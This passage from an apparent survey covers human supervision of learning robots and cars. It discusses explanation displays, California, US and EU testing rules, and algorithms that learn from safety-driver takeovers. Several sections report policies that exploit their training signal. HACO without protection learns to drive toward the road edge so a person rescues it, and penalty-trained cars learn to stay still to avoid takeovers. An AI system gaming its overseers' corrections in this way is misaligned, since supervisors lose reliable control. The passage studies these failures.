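Supervisors could intervene earlier if they knew what the policy was responding to. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built for this purpose. Their planner compares 146 possible trajectories and picks the one it scores as most like human driving. The researchers replaced its last layer with a network that first estimates the probability of labelled situations, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and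 then scores each trajectory using only those probabilities. The display shows the safety driver these probabilities as percentages. In simulation, the modified planner drove about as well as the original.

On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The display showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

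The cyclist case was more serious. The car stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and began engaging the automation at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner received no information about cyclists and had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency system had stopped the car each time. Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was an earlier, experimental one with known gaps.

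The team then showed recordings to larger groups online. After seeing the explanations, 8 of 9 Motional staff and 27 of 30 members of the public had a more accurate idea of why the car acted as it did, or were more confident in an accurate one. Some of the improvement may have come from everyone watching the same video a second time.

A study with 100 people included a control group, which saw information about the car's motion instead of the explanations. The team used recordings from Las Vegas, where a person drove while the planner ran in the background. When the planner's behaviour was surprising, the explanations helped people predict what the car would do in a changed situation. People who saw them scored 0.6 standard deviations higher, which puts their average ahead of about 73% of the control group if scores are normally distributed. The explanations made no significant difference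 when the behaviour was unsurprising.

None of these tests measured whether people took control sooner. The labels were also often wrong. When the network labeled a situation as present, the label was correct only 23% of the time on average. Kenny and colleagues argue that an inaccurate label can reveal what the planner has failed to learn, as in the cyclist case. That is useful to an engineer reviewing a drive, but a supervisor with one second to act can't investigate. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the project's own page acknowledges that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. The track tests had an engineer and a researcher in the car as well as the driver, and a second person is probably better placed than the driver to read such a display.

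Explanations may be most useful after an update. If the engineers retrain the policy overnight, a supervisor who has learned how it behaves will have wrong expectations the next day. A short session at low speed, with someone reading out the display, would let the supervisor find out what has changed.

### Rules for test cars in California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. A manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy them. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for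 light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also present a "structured safety case" covering hardware, software and operations.

Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code sets out the test driver's duties. The driver must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and be able to take over immediately. Only employees, contractors and other people the manufacturer designates may be test drivers.

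Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an apparent traffic violation. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, 2026). Depending on the permit, manufacturers must also report collisions, immobilised vehicles and system failures that affect driving.

These requirements fit poorly with a policy that changes between runs. Suppose a test car drives 200 miles a day and its engineers retrain the policy every night. When the car reaches 50,000 miles, it will be using its 250th policy, which will have driven only 200 of those miles. The Vehicle Code gives the test driver the same duties regardless of the policy's age. A safety case has to cover the software, but one written for last month's policy is weak evidence that today's is safe. The team should therefore agree with the DMV in advance on which updates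 need a new review. It should also keep every version and record which one drove each trip, because it may replace the policy three times before it has to answer a police notice.

The state's rules cover road vehicles. Delivery robots on the pavement usually come under separate state or city rules.

### US rules for drones

Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers most commercial drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg). CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a team of observers must keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, and that flying out of their sight requires an individual waiver. In November 2026, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised the company Skyways to fly from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform in the Gulf, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026).

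In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a standing rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The law firm Knobbe Martens lists flight testing among the uses the rule would cover. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline that month. For now, a team that wants to train a drone on such flights needs individual permission.

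Part 107 requires an inspection before each flight and a pilot who can direct the drone, but it does not require new approval when the drone's policy changes. Keeping a drone in sight does not guarantee that the pilot can take over in time, because a pilot 200 m away may see the drone but be unable to tell whether a branch is 2 m or 10 m in front of it. FAA rules do not cover indoor flights, so a netted indoor space is the simplest place to test a new policy.

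### European rules for machinery and vehicles

Delivery robots in the European Union come under machinery law, while powered wheelchairs count as medical devices. Directive 2006/42/EC governs machinery until 19 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess and reduce risks before they put a machine into service, but has no specific provisions for control software that changes as it learns. The directive exempts research machines in temporary laboratory use, but not those tested on a public pavement.

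Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and deals directly with "self-evolving" behaviour. Manufacturers must include the ways they expect the behaviour to evolve in their risk assessment. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. Anyone who makes a change the manufacturer did not plan, including a change to software, may take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that stays fixed during each run and changes only when engineers retrain it.

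Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving the driving system of a fully automated road vehicle. A manufacturer that changes an approved system must inform the approval authority, which decides whether the change needs new tests. This procedure suits occasional updates to a finished product better than nightly retraining of a prototype. Permission to test prototypes on public roads comes mainly from the member states, so a team that tests in several countries may need a separate permit in each. Germany, for instance, requires a testing permit from its Federal Motor Transport Authority.

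## Learning from takeovers while the robot drives

When a supervisor takes control to prevent an accident, the robot's log records what the person did, what the policy would have done at that moment, and how long the robot had driven without help. All of this can train the policy, and the methods differ mainly in how much of it they use.

### The loop

Most of these methods repeat the same steps several times a second:

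1. The policy reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. The supervisor either lets the robot carry out the action or takes over and steers.
3. The program stores the state, the policy's action, the person's action (if there was one) and the next state.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy, either immediately or after a batch of drives.

The policy can keep proposing actions while the person steers. If a delivery robot heads for a parked bicycle and the supervisor steers left, the log contains two actions for the same state, "straight on" from the policy and "left" from the person. Some teams use such pairs as comparisons when they fine-tune large models.

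Unlike DAgger's labelling, a takeover also lets the person see the robot respond to their steering.

### Copying only the person's actions

Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, is the simplest method. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it drive. They added the person's actions during takeovers to the demonstrations and discarded everything the robot did by itself. They then retrained the policy on the combined data by behaviour cloning and repeated the process.

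They tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a simulated two-lane road. A safety driver monitored the car while a second person, who could see the simulated traffic, taught it with an extra steering wheel and pedals. Training began with 10,000 demonstrated actions, and each later round added about 2,000 more.

On five test layouts, the HG-DAgger policy never hit a car or left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy trained only by behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The reported rates imply that the DAgger and behaviour-cloning policies each drove about 1 km. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre has a 37% chance of avoiding any over that distance, so the difference in collisions could easily be due to chance. The six road departures are harder to attribute to chance.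 Kelly and colleagues caution that the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

HG-DAgger also estimates where its policy is unreliable. It trains several networks and measures how much their outputs differ. It then sets a threshold equal to the average difference over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it. A robot could use a measure like this to alert a person when it needs help.

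### A drone between fruit trees

*Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards* (Wei, Ragbir and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on a 1.8 kg drone that flew between rows of trees with a forward-facing camera. One network, trained beforehand on 110,551 orchard images, compressed each camera image into 256 numbers. A second network used those numbers and the drone's motion to choose a turning rate.

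When pilots had full control, they sometimes flew above all the trees or very slowly, which made the training results inconsistent. The software therefore kept the drone at a constant height and a speed of 0.6 m/s, and the pilot could control only the turning rate.

Training used about 35 minutes of human flying. Judging by the number of samples, about 26 minutes came from the first demonstrations, and the three rounds of takeovers added about 5.7, 2.8 and 0.7 minutes. After the third round, the average takeover rate on the training rows was below 10%. If that rate is a share of flying time, the pilot still had control for up to 12 seconds of the two-minute flight along a 73-metre row.

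The study reports takeover rates and distances flown before a takeover, but no success rate. In a walnut orchard it had never seen, the drone flew the full length of a row, about 150 m, without help. It needed help in an almond orchard with narrower rows and denser branches. It also had trouble with gaps in a row of trees and at the end of a row.

Wei and colleagues compared their policy with two others, a small neural network and a policy that used the earlier forest drone's hand-chosen image features. All three learned from takeovers by the same pilot, who did not know which policy was flying. After three rounds, the new policy needed significantly less help than the forest drone's method (p = 0.003). Its lead over the small neural network was less certain (p = 0.07). The comparison shows that the way a drone processes images affects how much it learns from takeovers, but it didn't include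 other kinds of feedback.

### Penalising takeovers

A policy that copies only recoveries is not directly trained to avoid the situations that require them. An early remedy was to penalize each takeover as a failure. *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) did this with a drone that had to reach a goal among obstacles.

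The hand-written reward gave the drone up to 7 points per step for flying towards the goal at 0.2 m/s, and deducted 5 points for every step under the person's control. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the actions the drone chose itself, but the value function carried the penalty back to the actions that came before a takeover. A separate cloning term trained the policy to copy the person's actions from takeovers.

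The main comparison used a simulated teacher. A planning program did the steering, and a classifier trained on real people's takeovers decided when to step in. The researchers then removed the teacher and tested each policy in ten new layouts:

| Training method | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Takeover penalty and copying | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning from collisions | 22.5% |
| DAgger | 24% |
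| Behaviour cloning | 40% |
| Takeover penalty without copying | 42% |

The last row shows why copying is needed. That policy performed acceptably with the teacher present, but it had never learned what to do in the most dangerous states because the teacher had always steered in them.

The researchers also trained a real 1.6 kg drone among foam pillars, with a human operator. They began with a policy from the simulator and adjusted it using 100,000 frames of human flying. Takeovers became much less frequent, but not as rare as in simulation, where the rate fell below 1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors and a delay of up to 0.4 seconds made the real task harder. They considered it too dangerous to test the real drone without an operator, so they did not measure a collision rate for the policy flying alone.

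### Learning from the absence of a takeover

A person who lets the robot continue also provides information. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) assumes that the robot's driving is good enough until shortly before the person takes over. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, turn this into conditions on a function Q(s, a), which here measures cost, so lower is better:

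- When the robot drives without a takeover, the cost of its action should be at most a threshold B.
- In the last moments before a takeover, the cost of its action should be above B.
- During a takeover, the person's action should cost less than every other action.

The algorithm penalises each violation in proportion to its size. With B = 0, an approved action with a cost of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3, and an action with a cost of −0.2 just before a takeover adds 0.2. The algorithm adjusts Q to reduce the total penalty on all the data so far, and the robot then takes the action with the lowest cost.

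The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to drive round a sharp corner. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, which was about 3 m of driving. The table gives the number of steps each method needed to learn to avoid collisions, and how the car drove after 24 rounds of training:

| | Human steps | Total steps | Jerkiness of steering | Average distance from obstacles |
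|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Never succeeded in 1,680 | Never succeeded in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

EIL needed about one minute of human driving. HG-DAgger needed less, but the car it trained weaved from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches between takeovers.

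One minute was enough partly because the policy was simple. The car had a map and chose among 64 short manoeuvres using a weighted sum of four measurements and a constant, so it had only five weights to learn. It also practised the same corner from nearly the same starting point each time. A network that takes camera images as input has far more to learn.

### Values without a reward

EIL separates good driving from bad, but its cost function does not predict what happens later. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduces HACO, which learns a value function that predicts later outcomes, without a hand-written reward. During a takeover, HACO raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action it replaced. It then spreads these values to earlier states. It also encourages the policy to vary its actions,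 so that the car explores what the person will permit.

The value function describes how the robot and the person drive together, so it can assign a high value to a state in which the person rescues the robot. A policy can then learn to head for the edge of the road, because the person will take over and drive well from there. When HACO's protection against this was removed, the policy failed in tests without a person to take over.

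The protection is a second value function, which predicts the cost of future takeovers. The policy maximises the first value minus the second. The cost of a takeover depends on the angle between the two actions, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the robot's action and the person's)

The penalty is 0 if the robot's and the person's actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposite, and it applies only at the first step of the takeover. If the person reacts late, the robot may already be correcting its mistake. The two actions then agree, and the penalty is small. This method worked better than a fixed penalty of 1 for every takeover. However, the formula ignores the size of an action, so a robot that brakes gently when the person brakes hard gets no penalty.

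People trained HACO in driving simulators. Its successor, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), gives the human's action a fixed target value of +1 and the agent's overridden action a fixed target value of −1. PVP4Real adapts this method to physical robots.

### PVP4Real, step by step

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) starts with an untrained policy and no reward. The program runs the loop described above every 0.2 seconds. It stores takeovers in one collection and the robot's own driving in another, then draws equal numbers of examples from both for each update, so that rare takeovers still have enough influence.

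Let a_h be the person's action and a_r the robot's. The first loss applies only during takeovers:

takeover loss = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_r) + 1)²

It pushes the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1. The second loss applies to every step, whoever was driving:

spreading loss = (Q(s, a) − γ × max Q′(s′, a′))²

Here a is the action the robot carried out, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Q′ is a copy of the value function that changes more slowly, which keeps training stable. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This is *temporal-difference learning*, which moves each value towards the value of what comes next. The usual formula also adds the reward for the current step, which PVP4Real sets to zero.

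The policy has its own loss:

policy loss = −Q(s, π(s)) − log π(a_h | s)

The first term favours actions with a high value. The second, behaviour cloning, applies only during takeovers. PVP had no behaviour cloning term, and adding one keeps the policy closer to the person's driving.

Suppose a robot approaches a box at 1 m/s and can only go straight or turn left. Let γ be 0.9 and let every value start at 0. The person takes over at the third step:

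| Step | Distance to box | Robot's action | Person's action | Final value of "straight" | Final value of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 m | Straight | None | 0.81 | No data |
| 2 | 1.2 m | Straight | None | 0.90 | No data |
| 3 | 1.0 m | Straight | Left | −1 | +1 |

At first the takeover loss is (0 − 1)² + (0 + 1)² = 2, and the spreading loss is zero. Suppose the first update moves the two values at step 3 halfway to their targets, to +0.5 for left and −0.5 for straight. The target for step 2 then becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the next update raises the value there, and later updates raise the value at step 1. With enough updates, the values approach those in the table. (The spreading loss also acts on the left turn at step 3 and can pull its value below 1, which the example ignores.)

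At step 3, turning left is now worth 2 points more than going straight. Minimizing the cloning term also makes the left turn more likely. The term is 2.3 when the policy gives the left turn a probability of 10%, and it falls to 0.1 when the probability reaches 90%.

Driving straight at steps 1 and 2 ends up with a positive value, even though it led to a takeover, because the formula uses the value of the best action at step 3, which is turning left to avoid the box. Real robots choose among continuous speeds and turning rates, so a program cannot check every action, and algorithms of this kind usually use the policy's own action instead of the best one. The target for step 2 is therefore −0.9 as long as the policy would still go straight at step 3, and +0.9 once it has learned to turn.

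### Fifteen minutes in a corridor

The researchers trained a four-wheeled delivery robot in a corridor 20 m long and 2.5 m wide, with obstacles and people walking about. The policy received colour and depth images but no map or position. Training took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time. The comparison policy learned by behaviour cloning from about 2,000 steps of demonstrations. Each policy had 20 trials per sub-task:

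| Sub-task | Success rate, behaviour cloning | Success rate, PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving the length of an empty corridor | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding a stationary obstacle | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Avoiding a walking person | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Emergency stop, then moving on | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The cloned policy often got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. During PVP4Real's training, a person could correct the robot whenever it got into such a position.

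In a second task, the delivery robot and a four-legged robot each learned to follow a person, using the person's position and size in the camera image. When the person turned sharply, which had not happened in training, the four-legged robot succeeded in all 20 trials with PVP4Real and in none with cloning. The demonstrations probably never showed the person leaving the camera's view, so the cloned policy could not recover when that happened.

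These are strong results for so little human time, but three failures in 20 with stationary obstacles would be far too many on a pavement. The trials also don't show how much the result would vary if someone else trained the robot. The only comparison on real robots was with behaviour cloning, so the trials show the benefit of takeovers over demonstrations, but not of learning values over copying the takeovers.

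Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real with other takeover methods only in simulation. The teacher was a driving program trained on 20 million steps, which took over whenever it assigned the learner's action a low enough probability. PVP4Real needed less help than EIL, HACO and PVP, and it completed more drives than EIL and HACO. But unlike a person, this teacher checks every action immediately and never gets tired. It also reached the destination in only about 80% of its own drives.

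### Human teachers, in a simulator and on a campus road

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, provide a comparison with human teachers. They used a driving simulator in which people could take over with a steering wheel. Their own method, H-DSAC, extends PVP by estimating the spread of each value as well as its average. Each method in this table trained for 50,000 steps and then drove in ten new scenarios:

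| Method | Steps driven by a person | Safety cost in training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 56 | 30% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 37,100 | 49 | 70% |
| PVP | 15,700 | 34 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 14,800 | 32 | 83% |

The safety cost counts collisions with vehicles and obstacles. Intervention Weighted Regression copies both the person's actions and the robot's actions that the person didn't override, but gives the person's more weight. The two methods that learn values needed less than half as much human driving as the two that copy actions, and succeeded more often. This is the best evidence here that learning values helps. The difference between PVP and H-DSAC is too small to mean much with only three training runs each.

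The best method that learned from a hand-written reward reached 77%, but it needed a million steps and had a safety cost of about 7,400. Human supervision prevented most of that damage, but even people who drove the whole time had a safety cost of 23 in 50,000 steps, so a real car would need additional protection.

The researchers then trained a real vehicle with H-DSAC on campus roads at Tianjin University. Separate software detected obstacles and converted them into 240 distance readings. The policy also received the vehicle's speed, its position in the lane and the next 30 points on the route. Training lasted 100,000 steps. The paper reports this as about two hours, but at ten steps a second it would take 2.8 hours.

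| Training steps | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | The vehicle drove almost randomly, with frequent takeovers |
| 10,000 to 40,000 | It learned to drive straight, but its speed fluctuated |
| Around 50,000 | The researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers rose sharply |
| Around 60,000 | Takeovers became less frequent again |
| By 80,000 | It could complete the training route without a takeover |

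The trained vehicle completed the training route and handled an obstacle, a stationary vehicle and a busy intersection on a second route. The study shows that a person can train a vehicle this way in an afternoon. The vehicle's reliability is unclear, because Li and colleagues do not report how many times they drove either route or how often the vehicle succeeded. They also do not report how another method would have performed on the same roads.

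### Does no takeover mean approval?

HG-DAgger ignores the robot's unchallenged driving. The other methods all use it, and EIL depends on it most because it labels nearly all of that driving as good enough. As with APPLE's button, this is reasonable only if someone is watching. The Tempe operator once looked down for 26.5 seconds, and a program that stored ten steps a second would have labeled 265 steps as good enough in that time.

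Suppose one in 20 of a robot's actions is bad, and an attentive supervisor overrides 90% of the bad actions and 2% of the good ones. Only 0.5% of the actions the supervisor leaves alone are bad. If the supervisor looks away half the time, this rises to 2.8%, which is still low mainly because most of the robot's actions were good to begin with. About 30% of the overridden actions were good, so the takeovers are misleading too.

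In experiments with simulated teachers, learning suffered when the assumption failed. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily their simulated teacher took over. A teacher that almost never stepped in taught the car very little, while one that stepped in too readily used many more human steps, because the car rarely got to make mistakes. In a separate racing game, where the teacher judged similar-looking situations very differently, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. In *Learning from Interventions*, an earlier account of the work, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues write that the method succeeds when the expert is consistent, and that supervising still takes alertness.

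Real supervisors become less consistent as the robot improves. In the orchard, the pilot found it harder to tell whether the drone was about to crash, and tended to wait until the last moment to take over. The seconds before such a takeover look like approved flying, although the pilot was only waiting to see what would happen. Wei and colleagues stopped after three rounds because more data of this kind could have made the policy worse.

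Even an attentive supervisor may tolerate driving they would not choose. For example, they may let a delivery robot pass 30 cm from a pedestrian because they think grabbing the controls would be worse. The small car trained with EIL kept an average of 0.40 m from obstacles, while the human driver kept 0.68 m. Tolerance can't fully explain the smaller distance, because the cloned car drove even closer without learning from any takeovers.

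A team can use its own data to test the assumption that unchallenged driving is acceptable. It can discard periods when a camera shows the supervisor looking away, then have someone review a random sample of the remaining unchallenged clips. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 100 clips, the share of bad clips is probably below 3%. If the reviewer objects to many of them, the team should train the robot to imitate only the takeovers and collect separate judgments of the rest of its driving.

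## When takeovers come late or are done badly

Even a supervisor who never looks away takes over only after the robot has gone wrong. Suppose a delivery robot turns towards a planter at second 0. The supervisor takes over at 1.2 seconds, swerves back, overshoots a little and has the robot driving straight again at 4 seconds. A naive program labels all unchallenged driving as good, the action at the moment of takeover as the mistake, and everything the person does as normal driving:

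| Time | What happens | Naive label | What the robot should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The policy turns towards the planter | Good | This was the mistake |
| 0 to 1.2 s | The robot keeps heading for the planter | Good | Turn back now |
| 1.2 s | The supervisor takes over, perhaps just as the policy starts to turn away | Mistake | Turning away was right, but late |
| 1.2 to 4 s | The supervisor swerves, overshoots and straightens up | Normal driving | Swerve only to recover |

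Working out which earlier action caused a later result is the problem of *credit assignment*.

### Late braking, weaving and needless stops

A robot that copies late corrections will make its own corrections late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) give the example of a person who always steps in just before the robot hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees, but not to stay on the path. They measured the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, which copies the person's actions during takeovers. A program stood in for the person, and the datasets were the same size. With long delays instead of short ones, the humanoid's reward fell from 4,165 to 3,343 and its runs ended in failure about three times as often.

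Weaving comes from copying the recovery swerve, as happened with the small car that HG-DAgger trained in the previous section.

A robot can learn to stop needlessly when it is penalised for every takeover. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a simulated car that lost a fixed amount of reward for each takeover learned to stay at its starting point, possibly because the takeovers were badly timed. If the person often takes over when the car is driving well, only staying still reliably avoids the penalty.

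*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) reports the same behaviour in a game where a spacecraft has to land. A program stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and a policy trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. The paper's remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy that already has some skill and penalises both stops and departures from that policy. In a related test, where the program judged every action, delaying the stops by 32 steps cut the success rate from 62% to 1% for the method that only avoids stops, while RIFT's rate stayed at 99%.

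RIFT handled missed stops better than needless ones in tests where a program, instead of a person, stopped the craft. When the program missed 99% of the stops it should have made, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time. When the program needlessly stopped about 99% of otherwise good runs, success fell to 61%, because RIFT had few examples of how a run should end.

### How people actually take over

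Real takeovers may not result from a single mistake. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. People stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress over a longer period. Their corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations.

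Because the corrections were imperfect, Teegavarapu and colleagues use them to guide exploration by adding a bonus to the value of the person's actions. With a single value function, this bonus would spread to earlier states and reward the robot for getting into trouble. They therefore keep a second value function without the bonus and use it to estimate the value of what happens next. The study used robot arms rather than vehicles, but a wheelchair user may well behave like its participants when the policy hesitates.

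### Learning which actions led to the takeover

Zhu and colleagues look for the mistake in a window of time before the takeover. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that the person has a cost in mind for each action and takes over when the total for the last w steps passes a threshold:

c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_w, a_w) > α

An attentive person has a low α and a distracted one has a high α. People can't state α as a number, but they can usually say afterwards how late they were. They grade each takeover from 1 to 4:

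- **1:** the robot had made a minor mistake.
- **2:** it had made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
- **3:** it was about to crash.
- **4:** it had crashed, or the person could no longer prevent it.

The program then compares pairs of driving segments. A segment that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided the person was at least as attentive during the uneventful one. Without this condition, the program might assign a higher cost to a slight drift that an alert person corrected than to a worse one that a distracted person let pass. The program fits the cost function to these pairs using the Bradley-Terry model, with each segment's total cost in place of its total reward. Turning towards planters will appear mostly in segments that end in takeovers, so its cost rises, while the cost of driving straight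 at a normal speed stays low because it also appears in many uneventful segments.

The comparisons alone gave poor results, so the program also adds random noise to the person's actions and trains the cost function to output the size of that noise. It then trains the policy to keep this cost low in every state and to copy the person's actions where the person drove.

People supervised the learner in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. On the highway, it had to get as far as possible through traffic in 500 steps. The other tasks were to cross a roundabout and to turn left across traffic at an intersection. In this table, a failure is a collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side:

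| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failures | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failures | Intersection: completed | Intersection: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Learning from comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

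The comparison method received at least as many judgments as there were takeovers, including 2,200 for the highway. EIL did worst on the highway because it treats any driving the human doesn't interrupt as good, which is wrong when takeovers are late. At the intersection, the completion rates were almost equal, partly because other cars crashed and blocked the road.

These tests suited LfDI because the researchers had the supervisors tolerate larger mistakes as the policy improved. LfDI also learned from extra drives without a supervisor. Without those drives, its failure rate on the highway rose to 50%, still well below the other methods' rates. The rate rose to 58% when the program used the planned level of delay instead of the person's own grade of the delay, so the method depends on people judging their delays well. LfDI also can't find a mistake made before the window begins, and it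 assumes that the person drives perfectly after taking over, so the policy still copies the recovery swerve.

### Moving the correction back in time

LfDI learns what to avoid before a takeover. *ChairNav* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also infers where the robot should have gone. It adapts a pretrained navigation model to a powered wheelchair with a forward-facing camera. One user rode the chair for about five hours and took over 1,117 times, but drove for only 0.48 hours in total, or about 1.5 seconds per takeover.

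For each takeover, the program does the following:

1. It derives a reference path from the user's recovery, using a procedure based on paths that people had marked as ideal.
2. It goes back through the camera images from the four seconds before the takeover.
3. From the chair's position in each image, it draws a smooth curve that joins the reference path without turning too sharply.
4. It trains the model to prefer this curve to the path the model had predicted from the same image, using direct preference optimisation, which a later section explains.

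If the user swerves away from a planter at 1.2 seconds, the chair learns a gentle turn that starts at 0 seconds or earlier instead of copying the swerve.

Training with these curves lowered the model's average position error on held-out takeovers from 0.173 to 0.161 m, while training on the same data without them raised it to 0.208 m. On a 1.61 km pavement route, takeovers fell from 55 to 28, and the average distance between them rose from 29.2 to 57.4 m. Most of the improvement came from leftward corrections, which fell from 38 to 15, while rightward ones stayed at 12.

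The evidence from real driving is thin. Huang and colleagues drove the route three times with each version but give detailed results for only one drive per version. On another route, the trained chair needed 80 takeovers in 1.9 km, or about one every 24 m, so the route may matter more than the training.

The method assumes that the reason for the takeover was already visible up to four seconds earlier. This is reasonable for a kerb or a planter. But if a child runs out one second before the takeover, the program will train the chair to turn away from an empty pavement. Huang and colleagues leave out takeovers at intersections and crosswalks, which probably removes some of these cases.

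### Projecting the correction forward

A person who takes over early creates a different problem. The robot never reaches the dangerous states, so it has no data on how to behave in them. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predicted states. The screen shows the supervisor where the car will go in the next second if it repeats its current action. If the supervisor takes over, the program predicts the next L states on that path and assumes that the supervisor's action would be better than the car's in all of them. For each predicted state s, it adds this loss:

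loss = −log σ(β × [log π(a_h | s) − log π(a_r | s)])

Here a_h is the person's action, a_r is the robot's, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. Reducing the loss makes the person's action more likely than the robot's. The policy also copies what the person did in the states where they drove.

A larger L covers more of the danger ahead but makes the assumption less accurate. Steering left may be correct for the next half second, but a second later the car may have to steer right to stay on the road. The best value of L in a driving simulator was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

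Five students trained cars in that simulator for 10,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes with this method. The trained cars completed 76% of new drives, compared with 46% for Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) and 1% for EIL. The students drove for 2,900 steps with this method and 4,900 with PVP. In separate tests with a simulated teacher, removing the loss on predicted states cut success from 81% to 42%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the projection.

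Forward projection works only if the takeover is early. In the planter example, it would add corrections for the moments after 1.2 seconds but would not correct the mistake at second 0. Huang and colleagues argue that it fails on a real wheelchair, where system delays, momentum and the user's reaction time make every takeover late. They did not report testing forward projection on their chair, and Cai and colleagues worked only in simulation.

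### Learning to act earlier from production cars

Carmakers already have large numbers of takeovers in their logs. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 of them from supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. They call a takeover imperfect if the driver acted too late, or took over when the car's plan was reasonable. A program that only moves corrections back in time would make an unnecessary takeover worse, so their method also considers keeping the car's plan:

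1. For each moment, the program collects possible six-second trajectories. Five are copies of the recorded drive, shifted earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The rest are the car's own 32 plans and random variations on them.
2. A scoring network learns from normal driving to prefer trajectories close to the recorded one. In the six seconds before a takeover, it learns to score the recorded trajectory below the alternatives.
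3. If an alternative from those six seconds scores clearly higher, it replaces the recorded trajectory as the training target. This happened about a third of the time.
4. The engineers retrain the part of the driving model that plans trajectories.

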